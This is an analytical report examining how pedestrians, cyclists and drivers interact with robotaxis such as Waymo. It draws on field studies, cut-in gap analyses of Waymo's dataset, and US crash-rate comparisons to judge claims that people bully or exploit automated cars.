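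### A family at the kerb

Some of the friction begins as a misunderstanding. Barry Brown, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Copenhagen, studied 18 hours of YouTube footage of Waymo cars and Teslas in traffic with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. Their paper, *The Halting Problem* (2023), reports that the cars sometimes failed to yield and sometimes failed to go when somebody yielded to them.

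In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street, wanting to cross where there is no crosswalk. The encounter goes wrong in four steps:

1. The car slows down as it approaches. The two adults wave it on.
2. It doesn't go. It stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds.
3. The family takes this as permission and starts to cross.
4. The car starts moving. They jump back onto the pavement, and someone in the back seat calls out an apology, explaining that the car is driving itself.

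People normally take a driver who is invited to go but stays still for 11 seconds to be giving way. The family naturally concluded that the car was doing the same. They judged by its movement, the cue that pedestrians in Leeds and Athens reported relying on most. The software was probably keeping its safety margin in case they stepped out. If so, the car may have set off because the family had stood still for so long, though only the company could check this.

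Two players of the game Leader would not have ended up in this position. The adults waved the car through, as a Leader player would, but it stayed where it was. By stopping for so long, the car in effect let them go first, but it moved as soon as they did.

A family of four tried to let a robotaxi go first, then stepped out in front of it as it pulled away. An observer who saw only the last two seconds could easily record this as taking advantage of the car. Some of the incidents that people describe as bullying may be similar mistakes, though nobody knows how many.

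YouTube clips can't show how often such scenes happen. The cars in them are also several generations old, and newer software may well handle the same kerb better.

### Complaints about the cars' own driving

CNN (2026) examined about 1,200 incidents involving Waymo, using public records, including calls for service, police reports and city council meetings. In hundreds of them, everyday situations confused the cars. A car in Austin appeared to cross double yellow lines and drive on the wrong side of the road, and one in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks with a passenger aboard. Others blocked or failed to stop for ambulances, police cars and fire engines. According to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises CNN's written report, many of the complaints came from San Francisco. Residents there described close calls involving pedestrians,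 cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered in a collision with Waymo cars that were blocking a bike lane.

Waymo replied that it completes more than half a million rides a week and that the uneventful ones don't go viral. At that pace, even if all 1,200 incidents had happened in a single year, that would be about one for every 22,000 rides. The true rate must be higher, because most people frightened at a crosswalk don't call the police or write to the council. Federal and state rules do not require the company to track near misses fully, and Maxwell reports that an Arizona proposal to make companies report them failed to advance. Waymo (2026) also publishes figures showing that its cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do, but those figures leave out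 people who were frightened and not hit.

These records are also lopsided because people report what a robotaxi did to them but rarely tell the police that they stepped out in front of one. A full log of near misses would help with both questions, since it would include encounters in which a person pushed ahead and the car had to brake.

CNN's report also helps to explain why the cars get stuck. Waymo says that when its software is uncertain it picks the safest option, which may be to stop. The car can also send a request to remote assistance staff, who suggest a manoeuvre that it may accept or reject. About 70 of these staff are on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines. With a fleet of nearly 4,000, that is more than 50 cars for each of them. Most cars need no help at any given moment, but a driver waiting behind one that does can't tell how long it will take to move.

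Some faults seem to recur from car to car. A cyclist in Austin told Fortune (*Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, 2023) that he saw a Cruise car drift into the bike lane and waited at the junction to see if it would happen again. Within minutes, two more had turned left into the same lane. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in one week the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos that did not stop when he tried to use a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* describes footage from the Austin school district of Waymos driving past stopped school buses at least 19 times.

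Fowler's crosswalk is relevant to Millard-Ball's prediction. Regular users of that crossing would have learned not to count on the cars stopping, while a frequent passenger may have learned that robotaxis brake for everybody. Both are generalising from experience, and either could be wrong at another junction.

### Whether the cars provoke hostility

Nordhoff and colleagues found that participants who mentioned stuck cars were also more likely to mention anger, and they think a stuck car encourages people to pass it and take advantage of it. That is plausible, but the interviews can't show which came first. People who already resent robotaxis may be more likely to notice and remember the ones that block a junction.

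In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2023) analysed 325 comments sent to the California Public Utilities Commission, which was deciding whether companies could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Software assigned a sentence to a theme if the sentence contained at least two of the theme's keywords. The largest themes were dangerous encounters and the lack of eye contact, gestures or other communication, with 76 sentences each. Blocked or slowed traffic had 52, and unpredictable driving had 26.

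About 230 of the roughly 420 matches concerned how the cars behave on the road. The other 190 were about things that better driving would not fix, such as poor access for disabled passengers (51), cameras and privacy (42), the lack of public consultation (25) and drivers' jobs (19). The software found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes several, including one from a person who had seen a Cruise car run a stop sign. It was also bad at finding praise, with only one match. Because of these gaps, and because people who write to a regulator tend to feel strongly, the comments are much more useful for showing the range of people's reasons than for showing how common each one is.

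Several commenters, like the interviewees, complained about the cars' stopping. One wrote that their "sudden, persistent stops" made other vehicles move more erratically. If so, an overcautious car can worsen the driving even of people who don't object to it. Another complained that the cars fail to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks. A company could not satisfy both commenters simply by making its cars more or less cautious.

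Nordhoff argues that researchers should treat resistance as a response to threats people perceive, many of them legitimate, rather than as an obstacle to remove. This is a useful alternative to calling the behaviour bullying, though it describes commenters better than people who step in front of a robotaxi for fun. Her definition of resistance is also broad, ranging from making excuses to sabotage.

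If bad driving were the main source of hostility, people who knew the cars best might be expected to like them least. A survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh points the other way. The city ran it between March and June 2021, and Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, reanalysed the answers. He puts the number of respondents at more than 1,200, but his table of safety ratings covers only 787. Combining its rows for people with and without a car gives these averages, on a scale where 5 is the safest:

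| Familiarity with the technology | Average safety rating | People |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely familiar | 4.0 | 162 |
| Mostly familiar | 3.9 | 254 |
| Somewhat familiar | 3.5 | 303 |
| Not familiar at all | 2.8 | 68 |

Bedekar concludes that education could build trust, but the pattern could also arise simply because people who like new technology tend to read about it. Being familiar with the technology is also different from having one of the cars block the road outside one's house. Companies were testing in Pittsburgh with people at the wheel in 2021, so few respondents can have been thinking of an empty car. The survey collected opinions, so it does not show whether those who rated the cars as safe were more considerate towards them or more inclined to step out in front of them. Among Nordhoff's 52 interviewees, feeling safe was associated with less resistance to the cars, but trust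 was associated with taking advantage of them.

How robotaxis drive is a good explanation for people's impatience with them. A driver stuck behind a stationary robotaxi has reason to honk, pull out or cut in, whatever he thinks of the company, much as drivers in Rochester passed a slow shuttle at crosswalks. The cars' driving is a weaker explanation for attacks on them. In the interviews, attacks are one item within a theme that also covers complaints on social media, and evidence of why people vandalise robotaxis has to come from elsewhere.

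The cars have also changed since the interviews. By December 2025, Waymos in San Francisco had become more assertive, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). One set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. If timid driving was what angered people, more assertive cars should anger them less, and drivers should find them harder to cut off. Pedestrians may see the change differently.

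## Human drivers who cut in front of automated vehicles

If many drivers think like the resident who told Nordhoff and colleagues that merging in front of the "robot car" saves time, we would expect them to leave less room when they cut in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured these gaps in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of about 104,000 traffic recordings that Waymo's cars made in several American cities.

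Each recording lasts 9.1 seconds and gives the positions of the vehicles around the Waymo car ten times a second. The researchers kept the 25,906 recordings in which the car was moving steadily along a highway or main road, and wrote a program to find cut-ins. The program counted a cut-in when a driver moved sideways into another car's lane, ended up ahead of that car and was within 25 metres of it on entering the lane. It found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars within 75 metres of the Waymo car. The gap in the table is the distance from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind.

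| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median slowing by the car behind over the next 2 seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

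The two-metre difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a great deal. If one cut-in is drawn at random from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo car has the shorter gap only about 57% of the time.

### Whether the gaps were closing

Alhuraish and colleagues class a gap under 5 metres as critical and one of 5 to 10 metres as a moderate risk, whatever the speed. The gaps ahead of the Waymo car look even shorter when measured in time. Based on the median speeds, the Waymo car was travelling at about 45 km/h, so it would cover 7.58 metres in 0.6 seconds. The same calculation gives 1.0 second for the human-driven cars, which were slower.

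But the cars that cut in were usually faster than the Waymo car, so the gap behind them was growing. In 645 of the 706 cases (91.4%), the Waymo car was not catching up with the other car when that car entered its lane. The paper says at one point that the Waymo car was at least as fast in these cases, which contradicts its own speed figures. It also describes the larger speed difference as a higher closing speed, which is true only while the overtaking car is still behind the Waymo car in the next lane.

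At the median speed differences, the gap in front of the Waymo car grows by about 1.9 metres a second, and the gap in front of a human-driven car by 1.1 metres a second. After two seconds, both gaps would be between 11 and 12 metres. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians as if they all came from one typical encounter, but it shows that a driver who thinks two seconds ahead could leave the Waymo car less room at first and end up with about the same margin. The Waymo car slowed only mildly, losing 2.4 km/h in two seconds, which takes about a tenth of the braking that passengers find comfortable.

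The one cut-in that the paper replays in detail is much more alarming. A driver enters the lane 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo car, brakes while merging, and ends up 5 metres ahead of the Waymo car, which is travelling 4.4 metres a second faster. At those speeds they would collide in 1.1 seconds. The Waymo car slows, and the danger passes within three seconds. The paper calls this case representative, but the gap was already closing when the driver entered, which was true of only 61 of the 706 cut-ins. Even among those 61, the median time left before a collision at that moment was 10.2 seconds, compared with 2.5 in the replay.

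The paper also gives a minimum distance, defined as the smallest bumper-to-bumper separation during the lane change. Its median ahead of the Waymo car is 12.10 metres. This is impossible if the gap on entering was 7.58 metres, because the minimum over a period can't exceed the value at one moment within it. The two figures differ by about one car length; the average car in a set of Lyft recordings was 4.38 metres long (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023, *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*). The most likely explanation is that the program measured the minimum between the centres of the two cars.

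Subtracting a car length from the closest distances leaves about 7.7 metres for the Waymo car and 8.8 for the human-driven cars. The Waymo figure then roughly matches the gap when the other car entered, as expected if the gap only grew afterwards, while the gap for the human-driven cars shrank slightly after the other car came in. Whatever the cause of the discrepancy, the two groups differ by only 1.1 metres at the closest point, compared with 2 metres on entering.

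### Exploitation or good judgement

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true. Some drivers may deliberately take gaps they would refuse in front of a human driver because they know an automated car won't speed up to shut them out, which is Millard-Ball's argument applied to lane changes. Others may have correctly judged that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, so a shorter gap in front of it is no more dangerous. The researchers count the larger speed difference as evidence of exploitation, since it suggests that the driver expects the car to make room. But it fits the second explanation at least as well, because a driver who is pulling away doesn't need the automated car to make room.

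Traffic conditions could also explain the difference, even if drivers think no differently about automated cars. The cars that cut in ahead of the Waymo car were travelling 14 km/h faster, which suggests different roads or emptier lanes. The researchers repeated the comparison using only cases in which the car behind was doing 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was 7.51 metres for 291 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 9.25 metres for 1,007 ahead of human-driven cars, so the speed of the car behind does not explain the difference. However, they did not match the cases by how much faster the car cutting in was than the car behind, which largely determines how much room it needs.

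Alhuraish and colleagues also could not account for how much space drivers had to cut into. An automated car that keeps well back from the car ahead gives people room to pull in, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from drivers' intentions. The extra room might explain why gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo car, since a driver who squeezes between two closely spaced cars is bound to end up near both. The researchers instead attribute the difference to the Waymo car's reliable braking.

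To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know which gaps drivers turned down. A driver who refuses a 9-metre gap in front of an ordinary car but takes a 7-metre gap in front of a Waymo has treated the two differently, whereas one who takes the only gap available may not have. It would also help to know how hard the car behind had to brake, because a driver who exploits an automated car relies on it to brake and make room, while one who merely judges the risk well has no reason to make it brake hard. Exploitation is therefore most likely to be found among the 61 cases in which the gap was closing, fewer than one in eleven. Comparing marked and unmarked automated cars that drive identically would show whether people respond to the fact that a car is automated or to how it moves.

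The counts also don't show whether drivers prefer to cut in front of the Waymo car. Each recording has only one Waymo car but may have many human-driven cars within 75 metres, so the larger total of cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars doesn't mean that any one of them had more cut-ins than the Waymo car.

The researchers recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra room ahead when there is traffic in the next lane. A car that slows for any gap shorter than 9.57 metres would also slow at 7.58 metres, though the researchers worry that a car set to slow at 9.57 might not react at 7.58. The extra room would give the car more time to react, but would also make it easier to cut in front of.

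### What Waymo's recordings leave out

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, checked the same dataset against traffic they had filmed themselves. In January 2023 they followed driverless robotaxis through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler in a helicopter, filming with a high-resolution camera, and worked out each vehicle's path from the footage. They checked the accuracy of these paths by timing by hand when vehicles passed 40 fixed points on the road.

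They then compared how queues set off at traffic lights, how cars followed one another and how they changed lanes. In all three, behaviour in Phoenix fell outside the range in Waymo's data. The data under-represented short headways (the time between one vehicle and the next) and abrupt braking, so anyone who relies on it alone may underestimate how varied and risky real traffic is.

Part of the reason may be how Waymo prepares the recordings. Its software estimates a vehicle's position at each moment from sensor data recorded before and after it, which gives smooth tracks but removes sudden movements. The clips also last only nine seconds, so they can't show a driver who waited half a minute for an opening, or the gaps the driver rejected while waiting, which are the data a study of exploitation most needs.

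Zhang and colleagues do not attribute all the differences between their data and Waymo's to processing. They filmed in one metropolitan area in 2023, whereas Waymo's recordings come from several cities before 2021, and the company changed its software in between. Few drivers can have had much practice with robotaxis before 2021, so Waymo's recordings leave out anything drivers have learned since, as well as the company's recent move towards more assertive driving. Missing abrupt cut-ins could make the two-metre difference too large or too small, depending on which group is missing more of them.

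### A Prius with a fake lidar

In a field experiment, researchers can at least hold the car's driving constant. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, had 18 men drive their own cars along a quiet 3-kilometre road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. They met a Toyota Prius that the same professional drove every time. On some runs it carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker, and he held the bottom of the wheel. Each run had three parts:

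1. The participant sat parked at the roadside as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment at which he would still pull out in front of it.
2. He then followed it for about a kilometre at roughly 60 km/h.
3. The Prius slowed to 40 km/h, which prompted him to overtake.

Participants accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of the Prius when it looked automated. Halfway through the automated runs, the researchers gave some of them a note saying that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do, and their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. After overtaking, they pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of the car, compared with 1.7 seconds when they had no information. A note warning that the car could not always detect its surroundings had no significant effect, perhaps because participants could see a driver ready to take over.

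Overall, drivers followed the Prius no more closely when it looked automated, as half kept further back and half moved closer. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence of shorter following distances, but it found no such effect. Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers take advantage of an automated car only when they are in front of it, because they expect it to keep its distance, whereas behind it they have to keep the distance themselves. The explanation is plausible, but their satellite positioning was accurate only to 4 metres, so they could have missed a small change in following distance.

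The accepted gaps were also very large. At 40 km/h, 7.6 seconds is about 84 metres, more than ten times the typical gap in the Waymo recordings, where both cars were already moving. Nobody actually pulled out, so lowering a hand too late carried no risk. The participants were all men, and most worked in science or engineering.

Simulator studies have found similar behaviour. In a German study of 17 people by Trende and colleagues, cited by Soni and colleagues, participants were more likely to accept a gap at a junction in front of an automated car when they were short of time. Paschalidis and Chen (2022), in *Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles*, describe a study by the British research organisation TRL in which participants accepted shorter gaps when more of the traffic was automated. Some said that an automated car would react faster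 and was programmed to avoid crashes. Their reasons seem to fit the good judgement that Alhuraish and colleagues describe, but drivers who wanted to exploit the car could give the same ones.

### Following an automated car

Unlike the Dutch experiment, several studies of real traffic have found that people drive closer behind automated cars. This matters because many collisions with these cars are from behind. Li and colleagues analysed recordings from 20 Lyft test cars on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, with 29,449 cases of a person following an automated car and 42,892 of a person following another human driver. People left an average gap of 1.34 seconds behind automated cars and 1.51 seconds behind human drivers, a difference of about 2 metres at 40 km/h. Earlier studies of Waymo's recordings had produced conflicting results, and one data set had only 274 cases of a person following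 an automated car.

Drivers may keep closer because automated cars are easier to follow. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the Lyft recordings to test three explanations for the shorter headways that don't depend on drivers treating automated cars differently. The automated cars may have been followed in different traffic conditions, varied their driving less, or had a different driving style. All three contributed to the difference. A driver who keeps closer behind a steady car may be responding to its steadiness without knowing or caring whether it is automated.

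Some drivers respond to how an automated car looks. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, describe a Chinese field test by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers who believed in the technology followed a recognisable automated car more closely, while sceptics kept further back. When the car was unmarked, neither group changed its following distance. Reddy and colleagues also ran a simulator experiment that varied the appearance and driving style of the car in front separately. They found that people left less room behind automated vehicles, both while moving and when stopped.

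People may also copy the traffic around them. In a Dutch simulator study, *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2023), participants' median headway was 2.09 seconds when all the other traffic was human-driven, 1.70 when half of it was automated and 1.35 when all of it was automated. Participants couldn't tell which vehicles were automated, so they can't have been exploiting them. The automated vehicles kept short headways, and the researchers suggest that participants picked up the habit from them.

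In the motorway simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers spent less time at short gaps as the share of automated trucks rose, but only because they were behind a truck more often, and people keep further back from trucks. Drivers spent 28.3% of their time behind cars at gaps of less than 1.5 seconds, compared with 13.2% of their time behind trucks. Neither figure changed significantly with the share of automated trucks.

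### Who goes first at a stop sign

Junctions with a stop sign on every approach are a better place to look for drivers pushing ahead, since neither road has priority and drivers must work out the order themselves. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* reports encounters at such junctions in the Waymo and Lyft recordings. Adding up its counts, the human driver went first in 190 of 474 encounters with a Waymo car (40%) and in 283 of 496 with a Lyft car (57%). The counts don't show who reached the junction first, so the percentages can't establish that anyone went out of turn. But if drivers routinely pushed ahead of every automated car, they should have gone first in most encounters with Waymo cars too.

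The difference probably lies in how the cars drove. When a Lyft car crossed second, it arrived an average of 7.35 seconds after the human driver had cleared the crossing point, compared with 4.68 seconds between two human drivers. For Waymo cars, the averages were 5.33 and 4.08 seconds. The study also tracked which vehicle would have arrived first if both had kept their speed. Drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car seem to have been due second more often than those who went ahead of a Waymo. They may have sped up to beat the Lyft car, or it may have hesitated when it was its turn, in which case they did not really cut in front of it.

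The study concludes that human drivers bully Waymo cars less often than Lyft cars, but neither had to brake hard to avoid the driver ahead. Lyft cars needed to brake at about 0.5 to 0.7 metres per second squared, much the same as human drivers did for one another, and Waymo cars at about 0.4. These rates are all far below the 3 metres per second squared of a comfortable stop.

### What drivers say they would do

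Surveys disagree about whether drivers intend to treat automated cars worse. Paschalidis and Chen cite a 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues in which people were more inclined to "bully" automated cars than ordinary ones, though their scores were low for both. Paschalidis and Chen's own survey examined moral disengagement, the ways people excuse behaviour they would normally think wrong. One way is to stop seeing the victim as a person, which is presumably easy when the driver's seat is empty. They also mention a 1975 experiment in which a car blocked other motorists, who were more aggressive when a curtain hid its driver. An empty seat may calm other people, as it did some of the residents Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed.

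Drivers in Wuhan, one of China's largest robotaxi markets, said they would be slightly less aggressive towards automated cars. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) asked 194 drivers how likely they were to make moves such as rushing a left turn across oncoming traffic. Their average aggressiveness score was lower towards automated cars in four of five situations and equal in the other. The largest difference was only 0.19 points on a five-point scale. The scoring also left out everyone who said they were unlikely or only slightly likely to make the move, so it may have missed the most careful drivers.

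The researchers also sent observers to ride in Wuhan's driverless taxis for two weeks, and they recorded 367 emergency stops. Judging from the researchers' statistics, about a third of these were to avoid vehicles that rushed at or in front of the taxi, typically on wide roads with traffic lights. The researchers suspect that human drivers were being aggressive towards the taxis. But without the same count for taxis with drivers, it is impossible to tell whether people in Wuhan rush at driverless taxis more than at others, or whether the driverless ones just brake harder.

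## What crash records show about cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers

The emergency stops observed in Wuhan caused delays, but pushing ahead of a driverless car does the most harm when it ends in a collision. The United States has the fullest public record of such collisions because companies there must report their automated vehicles' crashes to the federal government.

### How a crash becomes a federal report

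The duty comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the version in force since 16 June 2025. It applies when the software was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash:

- The company must report within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, if an airbag opened, if a vehicle had to be towed, or if any vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist.
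- It must report a lesser crash in the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that sum, it must report only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or if it hit another vehicle or an object.

Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact. Now, if a driver bumps into the back of a robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the crash doesn't appear in the federal data as long as nobody goes to hospital. The numbers of reports before and after the change therefore can't be compared directly. Waymo (2025) mentions the change in the release notes for its own data.

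The company writes the account of what happened and may ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential. Those parts then appear as blanks. The company doesn't have to report how many miles its cars drove.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They are researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Removing duplicates reduced the 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The researchers excluded a quarter of these because they were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 80 of the remaining 736 crashes to the police, and might have reported another 79.

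### Crashes per mile

Researchers compare robotaxis with human drivers by dividing the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven, because counts alone can mislead. For example, Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% lower than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

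Waymo bases its crash rate for human drivers on police records from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. It then raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, according to NHTSA, nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. Crashes in which an airbag opened are also down by 82%, which is a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust that comparison for unreported crashes.

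Robotaxi crash rates are fairly compared with the number of vehicles in crashes per mile driven by humans. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. Counting crashes instead of vehicles is a common mistake that lowers the human rate to 1.9 per million miles and makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

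In an independent check using a different method, Teoh and colleagues counted only the crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported, and compared them with police records for the same urban areas. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, though allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. They had 81% fewer injury crashes.

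The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. Austin had a slightly higher rate than human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain the San Francisco result.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". One limit is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out. The average for human drivers is also easy to beat, because it includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags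 open whether or not anybody is aboard.

### Cyclists and pedestrians

The figures for people outside cars are based on very few crashes. The table gives Waymo's count of injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, and the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The range in the last column allows for chance in Waymo's own count, using the method Waymo applies to its crash rates. Waymo doesn't give these ranges as numbers.

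| Person involved | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The cyclist count did not change between March and June 2026, although the cars drove another 51 million miles. With so few events, two or three bad weeks could noticeably change the percentage.

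The IIHS study found three crashes between a driverless Waymo and a cyclist, compared with about 2.5 expected for human drivers. That makes Waymo's rate 19% higher, but the plausible range runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high, so the result doesn't show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than human drivers'. The study also found one crash with a pedestrian, compared with an expected four, but that difference could also be chance.

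The two studies differ mainly in their crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark implies 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 0.05, even though it includes crashes without injuries. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes, and most of the rest is probably due to location. The IIHS comparison for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, where many more people walk and cycle.

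At the IIHS rate, about 14 cyclist crashes would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles, instead of the 65 expected under Waymo's own benchmark. Waymo's cars had nine, which is only a third fewer than 14 and could be luck. For pedestrians, the same calculation gives 23 expected crashes and 7 observed, a difference too large to be chance. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth for the streets its cars use, but most of its claimed advantage with cyclists comes from the company's estimate of how dangerous those streets are. The evidence that its cars are safer for pedestrians is stronger.

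### Three crashes with different causes

A report on a crash in Miami Beach shows how little it can mean that a driverless car was "involved". The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with robots, reproduces Waymo's account of what happened there at 8:56 one evening in July 2026:

1. A Waymo was driving north at low speed, yielding to a pedestrian who was walking along the parking lane.
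2. A car that had been standing at the opposite kerb pulled out, and the Waymo slowed to a stop.
3. The other car began a U-turn, and its front left side hit a cyclist riding south.
4. The cyclist and the bicycle fell. The bicycle slid into the front of the stationary Waymo.

The cyclist, who was hit by another car, went to hospital with serious injuries. The register's headline describes a crash between a Waymo and a cyclist and omits the other car, so anyone tallying headlines would count the injury against the robotaxi. If the bicycle had stopped a metre short of the Waymo, the company would probably not have had to report anything.

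The account does not explain the other driver's behaviour. A U-turn would have taken that car across the front of the Waymo, which had just stopped. The driver may have taken the stop as a signal to go, or may have been watching the robotaxi and missed the cyclist coming the other way. The Waymo may also have had no influence, and the driver may simply have failed to look. Only an interview or a video could settle this, and the report contains neither.

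(A cyclist who rode into a door that a robotaxi's passenger had just opened would also appear in the data as a crash with a cyclist. The cause there would be the passenger, or the place where the car had chosen to stop.)

In a 2023 crash, a human driver also hit a pedestrian first. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her and, according to Teoh and colleagues, likely injured her further. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that October. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully, which is a reason to be cautious about any company's account of its own crash.

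In the third case, on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The person supervising at the wheel was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Nothing suggests that the woman was counting on the car to stop because software was driving it.

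Uber's programme ended after the crash. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and now drives many millions every month. Its software predicts several possible paths for every moving person, wherever they are. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for any company between July 2021 and the end of 2024. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

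Some software still has the weakness behind the Tempe crash. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, a free driving system popular with researchers, in simulation. It never hit people using a crosswalk, but it hit people who crossed elsewhere in 79% of the tests. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases.

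Companies on public roads also differ, so Waymo's safety figures don't show how Avride's cars treat the people around them. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's software after vehicles running it had 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, some of the vehicles had changed lanes into the path of others. Avride recalled 223 vehicles that August.

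### Hard braking and collisions from behind

If robotaxis brake when human drivers would not, the vehicles behind should hit them more often. Rear-end collisions do make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 180. Human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes over the same distance, so Waymo had 48% fewer, compared with 96% fewer for collisions between vehicles at junctions.

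These 88 include cases in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead. Teoh and colleagues counted those cases separately from the ones in which the Waymo was hit from behind, using a smaller sample. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars hit the one in front twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though with so few cases the true rate could be slightly higher than for human drivers.

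Crashes in which someone hits a robotaxi from behind make up a large share of robotaxi crashes, mostly because the cars avoid other kinds. A car that almost never hits anybody else will be the one that gets hit in most of its remaining crashes, even if it brakes normally. If robotaxis had a strong tendency to brake without reason, they should be hit at a higher rate than human-driven cars, and there is no clear sign of that. Some unnecessary stops could still cause crashes, with smoother driving the rest of the time making up for them.

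The IIHS coding suggests that automated vehicles may help cause some front-to-rear crashes in which they don't hit the vehicle ahead. Across all companies, 53 front-to-rear crashes were serious enough for a possible police report. The automated vehicle struck the vehicle ahead in three, but the researchers judged it the likely or possible main contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, then, it had not hit the vehicle ahead. A sudden or badly placed stop is the obvious explanation, though the paper does not describe the individual cases, and some of these vehicles had a person at the wheel.

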